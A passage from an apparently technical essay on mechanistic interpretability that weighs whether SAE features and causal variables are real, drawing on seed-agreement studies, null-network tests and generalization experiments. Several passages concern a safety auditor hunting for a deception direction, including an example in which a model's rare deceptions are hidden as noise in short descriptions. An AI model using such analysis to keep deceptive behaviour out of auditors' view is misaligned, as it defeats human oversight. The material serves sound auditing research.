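How much this helps depends on the size of c. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the theory's founders, who expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits hardly matters for the text of *War and Peace*, his example, but it matters a lot for 200 yes-or-no labels, which take only 200 bits to send without any theory. When a researcher compares two variables, changing the language can shift the difference between their description lengths by up to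 2c, which may be larger than both lengths. *LT^2C^2* (2013) makes the same point about short sequences in general. There is also no limit on how unreasonable a language can be. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build one in which any chosen string has a very short program.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) calls grue a "small-n effect" because the choice of vocabulary matters less as learning problems get more complicated. This is right when the rival hypotheses disagree about the data. A variable that is wrong on 10% of cases needs about 0.47 bits of corrections per label, or 470 bits after 1,000 labels, which may be more than it saves by having a shorter description in the chosen language. But green and grue agree on every emerald examined before the date, so even a million more of those emeralds would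 add the same number of bits to both hypotheses and wouldn't reduce the advantage that the language gives one of them. The auditor is in this position as long as all her examples of lies come from role-play.

The theorem also assumes that both languages can express any computation, but the codes that interpretability researchers use cannot. An SAE can only add up dictionary entries, and no linear map can express the variable B2 in the matching-pairs circuit. When two languages differ this much in what they can express, the difference in description length may have no constant bound.

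### Do the network's own operations fix the language?

A better reply is to describe the network in terms of its own operations. A neural network takes weighted sums, applies a few fixed non-linear functions and moves information by attention. If we measure a variable's complexity by the operations the network would need to compute it, we can no longer choose the description language freely. Bushnaq and colleagues defend parameter decomposition on these grounds. Any combination of their components is a possible setting of the original network's weights, whereas an SAE or a similar tool adds its own architecture and may learn computations that the network could not perform.

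The matching-pairs circuit shows why it helps to measure description length in the circuit's own terms. In English, the shortest account of its behaviour is probably "compare each pair, then check whether the two results agree". That account includes B2, the comparison of the second pair, which the circuit never computes, so a preference for short descriptions of behaviour favours a false variable. In the circuit's own terms, including B2 makes the description longer, because computing it would take additional units that the circuit doesn't have.

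Measuring a description's length by the network's operations also makes the result depend less on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate an activation space and adjust the neighbouring weights to match, a piece that reads one direction and writes one direction still does so. The rotation therefore doesn't shorten the description of the false direction in the three-unit network.

But the operations don't determine how to measure simplicity. Someone still has to decide how many bits to count for each weight, whether ten rarely used pieces are simpler than one that is used often, and whether a job spread over two layers is one mechanism or two. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues note in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) that one can often rewrite a computation to use fewer or more layers, so layers are a poor guide to its basic units. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have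 no reason to believe that their penalties are the best ones.

The network's language may also be hard for people to read. Gauderis and colleagues divide the length of an explanation into two parts. The first describes the model's parts and wiring and depends only on the model. The second relates those parts to human concepts and depends on the reader. A variable like "in French or quoting a statute" can add little to the first length and a lot to the second. To use one length as a guide to the other, they have to assume that the regularities a network exploits are mostly ones that people can understand, a conjecture they call explanatory optimism. Only the first length should count when looking for natural variables.

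### Could a real mechanism be long and messy?

Even with the right language, the shortest explanation is the right one only if the network's mechanism is short, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that. Abudy and colleagues took small networks that solve simple language tasks exactly and optimised them further. An ideal objective would have kept these networks or found equally good ones. For matched parentheses, the exact network took 113 bits to describe. An evolutionary search with a standard penalty on large weights replaced it with a 1,140-bit network that fitted the training data better but did 10.7% worse on a thorough test. Gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all modern networks, also moved away from the exact solutions on the three tasks where the researchers could apply it.

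These networks are tiny, and Abudy and colleagues were studying training rather than interpretation. Still, someone looking for a short description of the 1,140-bit network might say that it matches parentheses. That description is nearly true, but it hides the network's most important fault, which is that the network sometimes gives zero probability to a valid next symbol.

An approximate network can also have a shorter total description than an exact one. A search that optimised the two-part formula itself on strings with two kinds of brackets replaced an exact 579-bit network with a 327-bit one that did 2% worse on the test. The smaller network saved more bits than its errors on the training data added.

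Gauderis and colleagues avoid that trade-off by first setting a limit on error, then looking for the shortest explanation within it. If a mechanism is messy, the search finds no short explanation, so the researcher learns that it is messy. But the limit must cover rare cases separately, because an average hides them. Suppose a model deceives its user on one input in a million. That is about 1,000 deceptions in a billion inputs, and identifying them takes roughly 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits in total. If the mechanism behind them takes 50,000 bits to describe, the shortest description of the model omits it and lists the deceptions as noise.

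## Does agreement across seeds and models show that a variable is real?

A search for short descriptions can end in a tie, or leave out a mechanism that rarely matters. Another way to test a variable is to repeat the search and see whether the variable turns up again. Researchers can repeat a search in three ways:

- Rerun the tool on the same network from a new seed. A variable that reappears doesn't depend on the tool's random starting point.
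- Retrain the network from a new seed and search again. A variable that reappears is a regular product of that architecture, data and training method, not an accident of one run.
- Search in networks with different architectures and, ideally, different training data. A variable that reappears there is probably useful for the task, or prominent in the text that all the networks learned from.

A variable can be natural in one network and missing from others, so its absence from other networks is weak evidence that it is not natural in the first. Finding the variable in both networks is not conclusive either, because both may encode a fact that neither uses.

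### When do two features count as the same?

The features of an SAE have no fixed order. If we shuffle the dictionary, feature 7 becomes feature 4,012 and nothing else changes. To compare two SAEs, researchers therefore match features by direction, using cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. That is far above chance, since two random directions in a 512-dimensional space have an average cosine of about 0.035, ignoring sign. But the threshold is fairly loose, because a vector that just passes has only about half of its squared length along its partner.

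The simplest rule pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, so several features can have the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The two rules usually give almost the same matches.

A crowded dictionary might produce false matches, since a feature with many neighbours is more likely to have another feature within 46 degrees of it (a cosine above 0.7) by chance. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small Pythia model in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. Crowded features reappeared more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. When they rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence, no pair passed the threshold. Matched features were also active on the same words, with a median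 correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. In this case, a cosine above 0.7 did identify true counterparts.

### How often do features reappear?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. An SAE feature has one direction for reading the activation and another for rebuilding it. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if both directions matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs trained on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model shared 42%.

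Training more SAEs turned up counterparts for more features, but slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features looked meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it would be active. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of just 0.10 and responded to groups of characters inside words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activation space rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

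A larger study had more favourable results. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They took one SAE as the anchor and estimated each of its features' reappearance rate as the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contained a match. The mean rate was about 0.75. About half of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

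This doesn't contradict the 30% figure, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the rebuilding directions and used dictionaries an eighth of the size. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

The type of SAE matters as well. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of features active, ReLU SAEs penalise activity instead, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature. Gerasimov and colleagues compared them on the same layer:

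| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The ReLU SAE agreed with its reruns far more than the TopK SAE with 64 active features, but it captured less of what the network had computed. Agreement rates therefore depend partly on the tool, and researchers can raise them without learning anything new about the network. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs. Among the features still in use, the share that three seeds had in common rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the setting they examined most closely, the penalty also cut the number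 of features in use from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary.

### What the stable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features matter more to the network than unstable ones, which is a reason to care about agreement. They deleted features from the SAE's reconstruction and ran GPT-2 on the result. Unstable features are active less often, on 0.18% of words and word fragments compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they deleted four unstable features for every stable one. Deleting stable features still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

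Stable and unstable features also differ in content. The word "substring" appears in the automatically written explanations of 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones, while stable features more often involve phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone.

This is good evidence that features that reappear are more important on average. It is weaker evidence about any single feature, particularly a rare one, because rare features tend not to reappear and their effects barely show up in average prediction loss.

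### Basis ambiguity

A feature can fail to reappear even though the network does represent something there. For example, suppose three arrows start at the centre of a clock face and point at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. Any point on the face lies along an arrow or between two of them, so we can reach it by adding positive amounts of at most two arrows. A second set of arrows, pointing at 2, 6 and 10 o'clock, also reaches every point with at most two arrows.

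Suppose a network's activations are spread evenly over this clock face. The two sets of arrows are then equally accurate and equally sparse, so which set the SAE learns depends on its random start, and it could also learn any of the infinitely many sets in between. Each arrow in the second set is 60 degrees from the nearest arrow in the first, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, SAEs that learned these two sets would have no features in common, although they describe the same plane. This is called basis ambiguity, which means that the data determine a subspace but not the directions that divide it up.

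Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where the subspace spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for another SAE's unstable features nearly as well as that SAE's own subspace did. They also reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly on every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The 20 features in the plane had helped generate the data, so a strict agreement test would have rejected real variables.

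The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear-cut than the evidence from the clock face, because the subspace is large. The unstable features have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole activation space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. On average, a random direction has a fraction r/d of its squared length inside a fixed subspace of r out of d dimensions. That fraction is 0.3% for a plane in GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 60% for a subspace with 60% of the dimensions, so two SAEs finding the same plane would be much stronger evidence than two SAEs finding the same large subspace. A classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features by their directions worked nearly as well on other SAEs, which is some further evidence of shared structure. But the researchers don't claim that basis ambiguity explains every unstable feature.

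If directions don't match across runs, a researcher should compare the subspaces they span, using random subspaces of the same dimension as a baseline. If only the subspace reappears, the claim should be about the subspace, and a patch should replace all of it. This may be too coarse for a safety auditor, because a plane that contains both lying and role-play could reappear in every run while the direction that represents lying remains unknown.

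The rest of the network can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. In the four-row network for "A and B", the pair A and B spans the same plane as their sum and difference. An SAE learns only from activations, but patching shows that the output depends only on the sum.

### Would more data make the runs agree?

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. SAEs trained on 5 million activations preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as the reference, but their features were mostly different. In one set of experiments on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million activations, and 29% did after 50 million.

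They also prove that a run on a fixed fraction of the data and a run on all of it will converge on the same features as the data grow, under four conditions:

1. Both runs pursue the same objective.
2. Both samples represent the same distribution of activations.
3. Training gets close to the best solution for its data.
4. The best solution is unique, apart from the order of the features.

More data would not help with the clock face, because it violates the fourth condition. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share in GPT-2 fell early in training and then levelled off, at about 8% after 10 billion training tokens. The unique best solution in the theorem also need not be the true one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that when an SAE's limit on active features is too strict, mixtures of the features that generated the data score better on its training objective than the features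 themselves. If one such set of mixtures is the unique optimum, more data will make every run agree on the wrong dictionary.

### Agreement between separately trained networks

Retraining the network introduces a similar ambiguity in the network itself. Suppose a linear network compresses an input x to h = Ax and reconstructs it as Bh. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace A with MA and B with BM⁻¹. The output doesn't change, because BM⁻¹MAx = BAx, but the internal state becomes Mh, so the distances between internal states for different inputs may change. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) proves that in this kind of network the training procedure determines whether separate runs agree on distances, because it selects M. Large trained networks are more complicated, and several of the paper's predictions failed on networks that didn't meet the theory's assumptions.

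*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Sun and Toneva (2026), offers a way to ask whether two networks use the same algorithm without first naming its variables. The method works as follows:

1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its answers on the task.
2. Check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map can translate each into the other.
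3. Repeat with many variants. The score is near 1 if each comparison comes out on top about half the time, and 0 if a network is always closer to its own variant.

To test the method, Sun and Toneva built networks by hand that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of their algorithms sort the list and two count duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

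They then applied the method to a task in which a model must name the person who receives an object. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and Pythia models share another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The method depends on already knowing which parts don't matter, and it compares whole algorithms rather than single variables. But the result shows why a variable's absence from one family is poor evidence against it in another. If Pythia lacked the signal that GPT-2 uses to track the order of the names, that signal would still be natural in GPT-2.

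### One dictionary for several models

Some recent tools look for shared features directly. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature number is supposed to mean the same thing in all four. The shared dictionary retained 96.6% of the variance that separate SAEs explained.

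Part of this agreement comes from the training. The objective rewards using one model's features to reconstruct another model's activations, and in half of the training steps the active features are selected jointly for all four models. Joint selection makes features active together by construction, so Ognev and colleagues also measured agreement with features selected separately for each model. With joint selection, an earlier shared dictionary had shown higher correlations between models than theirs did, but theirs did better with separate selection. The second comparison is more informative, although the encoders had still been trained to agree. The strongest evidence is that written descriptions of the features transferred between models, which the training never rewarded.

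*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes another shared SAE, trained on four model families. For 590 candidate features from a dictionary of 32,768, it compares the inputs that activate the feature most strongly in different models. The median overlap (inputs in both lists divided by inputs in either) was 0.569, equivalent to two lists of 100 inputs sharing about 73. These candidates are less than 2% of the dictionary, so the result doesn't show how well a typical feature transfers.

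### Do all models converge on one representation?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. If so, the variables on which they converge might be the real ones.

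The evidence for this claim depends on how similarity is measured. Global measures compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs, while local measures check whether two models give an input the same nearest neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that global scores are above zero even for unrelated networks, and that this baseline grows with the ratio of a network's width to the number of inputs. Deeper networks also tend to score higher by chance, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

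To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of inputs between the two models, repeated the whole search for the best layers, and used the resulting scores as a baseline. The trend towards global convergence then largely disappeared. Agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained, but agreement about the distances between them did not.

Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can remove a real trend, because the chance level of a maximum over layers changes from model to model. For one family of models, the correction changed the measured trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, the global trend kept its sign, so they regard global convergence as an open question. They are also sceptical of the evidence in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which distinguishes agreement about relations between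 inputs from agreement about distances. One of its measures is the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. In Shi and colleagues' data, about 88% of the links that two models shared simply joined an input to its nearest neighbour.

Even complete convergence between the geometry of two networks could leave open which variables either network uses. For example, changing the description of the four-row network from A and B to their sum and difference rotates and reflects the plane and multiplies every distance by √2. All the neighbours and relative distances stay the same.

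The inputs also contribute to the agreement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) observes that a representation depends on both the network and the data fed into it, so the networks alone are unlikely to explain why representations align. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the objection philosophically, arguing that apparent alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations and that a stronger test would examine how a representation functions within the whole system.

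### Repeating the search on an untrained network

A finding that comes from the inputs or the tool may also appear in an untrained network. This suggests repeating the analysis on one, where the finding should disappear if it depends on training. Interchange intervention accuracy can fail this test when the alignment map is flexible.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to SAEs. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. Some random versions kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word at the input, and others randomised them too. A language model wrote an explanation for each feature and used it to judge which highlighted words activated the feature. In the largest models, the scores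 for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where a word received new random numbers each time it appeared.

An SAE may find features in a random network because they were already present in the network's input. Suppose that an input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features in the text and D contains their directions. A layer with random weights W turns it into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the sparse list z, so an SAE can still find it. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation, and they also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser.

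The trained and random networks did differ in a measure of how many words activate a feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models, later-layer features still mostly responded to one word or a few.

Seed stability also distinguished the trained model from the random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the share of features that were stable across seeds collapsed. The features could still get high explanation scores, so those scores alone did not reveal the failure.

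### A statistical test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that researchers routinely compare trained networks with untrained ones. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested so many spots without correcting for chance.

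The proposed remedy is a hypothesis test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B networks that lack the mechanism in question, then computes

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks reaches the trained network's score, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is about 0.048. The choice of null determines what the test can show:

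| Null | Question it addresses |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Does the finding depend on training at all? |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | Was the information already in the embeddings? |
| One block random | Does the finding depend on what that block learned? |
| Activations randomly rotated | Does the finding depend on the individual neurons? |
| Partly trained network | Did the finding emerge late in training? |
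| Labels shuffled | Do the activations predict the labels at all? |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three sets of linear probes. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did better than probes on the random networks only in the middle layers.

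The third set predicted the locations of places from a Pythia model's representations of their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the difference between trained and random networks was about 25 standard deviations. So the trained network seems to have learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

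A network can still use information that fails this test. For example, a word's part of speech is often obvious from the word itself, so a probe can recover it even from a random network, but the trained network may still rely on it at every layer. Failing the test means only that the probe's score is not evidence of anything the network learned to compute.

### Errors that every run repeats

How much agreement should raise our confidence depends on how often a false variable would reappear. For one rerun, Bayes' rule gives

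new odds = old odds × P(reappears if natural) / P(reappears if false)

Suppose a natural variable reappears 75% of the time and a false one that arose from the tool's random start reappears 5% of the time. Each independent rerun in which the variable reappears then multiplies the odds that it is natural by 15. But if the false variable comes from something all the runs share, it may also reappear 75% of the time, and then more reruns don't change the odds.

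SAEs can agree for a trivial reason, such as starting from the same random seed. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and other researchers had used it to match features between neighbouring layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from its makers that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, so they think the matches probably depended on the shared seed. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each kept the training activations and their order the same across their own SAEs. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes features easier to match, so reruns on different text might agree less.

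Separate runs of a tool can also agree when the tool has learned very little. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions that have random feature directions or random activation patterns. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the trained ones. If two runs used the same frozen random directions, their dictionaries would match perfectly whatever the network had learned.

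The auditor's examples of lying all come from role-play, so her labels could produce agreement across seeds and models by themselves. A probe trained on them would find the role-play direction from any seed and probably in any capable model. It might well also do better than a probe on an untrained network, because a network has to learn to recognise role-play. She would discover the error only by testing the probe on different prompts.

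Reruns are just as uninformative when a search always breaks ties the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input X into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Either unit alone produces the right output when the other is set to 0. If a search for the smallest sufficient circuit tries A first, it will return A alone every time, on this network and on every retrained copy with the same design. We can expose the mistake by setting B to 1 when X is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only A predicts 0.

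## Does success in new contexts show that a variable is natural?

Reruns repeat any error that comes from the data, so exposing such an error requires changing the data. The fourth test therefore checks whether a variable found in one set of contexts still works in others. Geiger and colleagues defend this test with an argument about what explanations are for.

### Matching pairs, then arrows

Suppose a child learns the matching-pairs task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. We explain her success by saying that she compares the two items in each pair and then compares the two results. Then we replace the faces with arrows that point up or down. If the explanation is right and she can tell up from down, she should manage the new version, because she already makes the comparison and only has to apply it to arrows. If she fails, her internal variable for the second pair represents, at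 best, whether two faces are the same, not sameness in general.

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. We see only a small sample of what a system does, and nobody can list every case of an open-ended task.
2. We therefore want explanations that predict what the system will do in cases we haven't seen.
3. An algorithm predicts those cases only if the system fits new inputs into the same template, so that a pair of arrows gives "the second pair matches" the right value.
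4. Variables native to the way the system works will probably do this, while there is little hope for variables that are foreign to it.
5. Success on new inputs therefore favours native variables.

Someone who only wants to explain a fixed list of inputs can reject the second premise, and Geiger and colleagues accept that a very flexible alignment map may be all that person needs. A safety auditor has to accept the premise because she cares about inputs nobody has tried yet.

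The fourth premise is the doubtful one. Geiger and colleagues support it by pointing out that systems that learn hard tasks tend to find compact, general solutions, and that researchers tend to propose compact, general algorithms. Experiments also provide some support. Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't guarantee that a map will work on unseen inputs, and their maps for untrained Pythia models did fail on new names. In an artificial task used by Grant and colleagues, maps whose patches stayed closer to natural activations transferred better.

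But in the matching-pairs circuit, a false variable can succeed in a new context. The variable, B2, is only the agreement between D1 (whether the first pair matches) and D2 (the answer, computed in one step). If the circuit gets D1 and the answer right with arrows, D1 and D2 agree exactly when the second pair matches. B2 then works perfectly in the new context, although the circuit never compares the two items in the second pair.

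The circuit's mistakes are more informative than its successes. Suppose the second pair is two upward arrows. A network that really compared them and wrongly classified them as different would give the wrong answer whatever the first pair was. A one-step circuit could go wrong only when the first pair matches. D1 would then be 1 and D2 would be 0, so B2 would be "differ". If the first pair differed, D1 and D2 would both be 0, so B2 would be "match". B2 would therefore have different values for the same two arrows, which shows that it doesn't depend on those arrows alone.

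A foreign variable can also succeed because a powerful map, trained on enough different names, has learned the general rule itself. The researcher can check for this by training the same kind of map on an untrained network and testing both maps on the new inputs.

### Four kinds of generalization

Researchers use "generalizes" for at least four different results:

1. Reading: a probe fitted in one context gives the right labels in another.
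2. Changing: setting the variable still moves the output in the intended direction.
3. Predicting: researchers can use the variable to forecast what the model will do on new inputs.
4. The causal relation staying the same: the output depends on the variable in the same way as before.

A variable can pass some tests in new contexts and fail others. Suppose that raising a refusal variable by 1 adds 2 to the log-odds of a refusal in ordinary English prompts, but only 0.2 in prompts written as computer code. A probe may read the variable equally well in both, and raising it makes refusals more likely in both. But its causal effect is only a tenth as large in code, so an increase that reliably stops harmful answers in English may do almost nothing there.

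Woodward calls a causal relation invariant if it continues to hold under a range of changes, and his criterion of stability is based on this idea. Invariance comes in degrees. The force in a spring is proportional to how far it stretches, up to a limit. This law explains how the spring behaves within that range even though it fails outside it. A claim about a variable in a network also needs a range, which researchers find by testing the claim in new contexts.

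### Predicting when a model will be wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that causal variables help with prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, they tested whether variables located on familiar inputs could predict which unfamiliar inputs the language model Llama 3 8B would answer incorrectly.

The researchers used five tasks, in which the model had to name the person who receives an object, judge whether a price lies between two bounds, recall facts, answer multiple-choice exam questions, or follow instructions in a test called UnlearnHP. They then changed the inputs without changing the task, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, translating the names or adding typos. They chose ten changes that made the model less accurate.

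Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Use distributed alignment search (DAS) on familiar inputs to locate a variable that the model needs for the task.
2. Run the model on a new input and record the variable's value and the model's answer.
3. Copy that value into runs on several familiar inputs that the model answers correctly.
4. Count how often the output is the one that the algorithm predicts for that value. In the simplest tasks, this is the answer the model gave to the new input.

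If the copied value works in most of these runs, the model probably processed the new input in its usual way, and the method predicts that the model's answer is correct.

Huang and colleagues compared this with two common alternatives. One is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. The other is a linear probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activation at the end of the prompt. Half of the test answers were right and half were wrong. The table gives the AUROC in six of the ten settings. For confidence, it shows the best of four versions of the score.

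| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts, another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Facts, new examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
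| UnlearnHP, new wording | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten settings, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The probe did better on familiar price questions, scoring 0.955 to the simulation's 0.907. When the currency changed, the probe's score fell to 0.627, not far above guessing, while the simulation's fell only to 0.856. A researcher who compared the two methods only on familiar inputs would have chosen the one that generalized worse to a new currency.

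The method needs a good deal of prior knowledge. Someone must already have proposed an algorithm for the task, and the only known structure the exam questions shared was their multiple-choice format. Knowing how to extract the answer from the model's text also helps. A simpler version that looked only at the first few words or word fragments scored 0.624 on the currency change.

These results show that variables with a causal role in the task predict better in new contexts than features chosen without regard to causes. They don't compare native causal variables with foreign ones, because every map was linear and the algorithms came from earlier research. But they suggest a way to choose between two maps with similar interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Huang and colleagues would prefer the one that better predicts the model's errors. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA but predicted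 errors poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

### Inputs on which rival rules disagree

A translated prompt is a new context, but it may not distinguish between the explanations a researcher wants to compare. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) designed their test inputs to distinguish between two rules. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets, and both rules fit all the training data. One rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The other also requires proper nesting, so that no bracket closes before it opens. The test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were not properly nested.

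All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On the test strings, some followed the counting rule and others followed the nesting rule. A few, all with one layer and trained without a penalty on large weights, followed a third rule, which accepts any string that starts with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it accepts half of the strings that they should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

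| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-bracket rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | accept | accept | accept |
| `())` | reject | reject | accept |
| `())(()` | accept | reject | accept |
| `)(` | accept | reject | reject |

The first-bracket rule would have given the same answers as the nesting rule if every test string had started with a closing bracket, like the last one in the table, and the same answers as the counting rule if every test string had started with an opening bracket. Li and colleagues noticed the third rule because they compared the models' answers on each string as well as their overall accuracy.

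They also tried to use a model's attention on familiar strings alone to predict which rule it would follow. In some models, an attention head picked out either the positions where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones or all the other positions. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the test strings.

The researchers then removed these patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly. Models with heads that had always attended to the positions that break the nesting rule became worse at applying the rule. Models with heads that had attended to either set of positions, depending on how the string ended, became better at applying it. This second attention pattern had therefore predicted use of the rule even though it made models worse at applying it.

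A variable can predict behaviour in new contexts without helping to produce it, as a symptom can predict the course of a disease. This is enough for Li and colleagues, who want to forecast behaviour rather than find its mechanism. Showing that a variable is natural, though, requires an intervention as well as successful prediction. Li and colleagues' forecasts also relied on comparing hundreds of models trained on the same task, which is rarely possible for large language models.

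### Steering beyond the original prompts

Steering vectors test the second kind of generalization because people usually apply them to prompts other than the ones used to make them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes earlier work by Daniel Tan and colleagues, who found that steering usually has the intended effect on average but can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual prompts. Some behaviours could not be steered at all, and vectors often worked less well when the form of the prompt changed.

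Braun studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality, and made steering vectors from seven types of prompt. Different prompt types gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but the directions worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same sets of questions. A steering vector's success is therefore poor evidence that it is the model's own direction for a behaviour, since several other directions succeed too. Braun's explanation is that many behaviours are represented non-linearly, so no single direction captures them well.

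Researchers can partly predict which vectors will work. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested six models on 38 datasets. They started from activations for answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't, and computed

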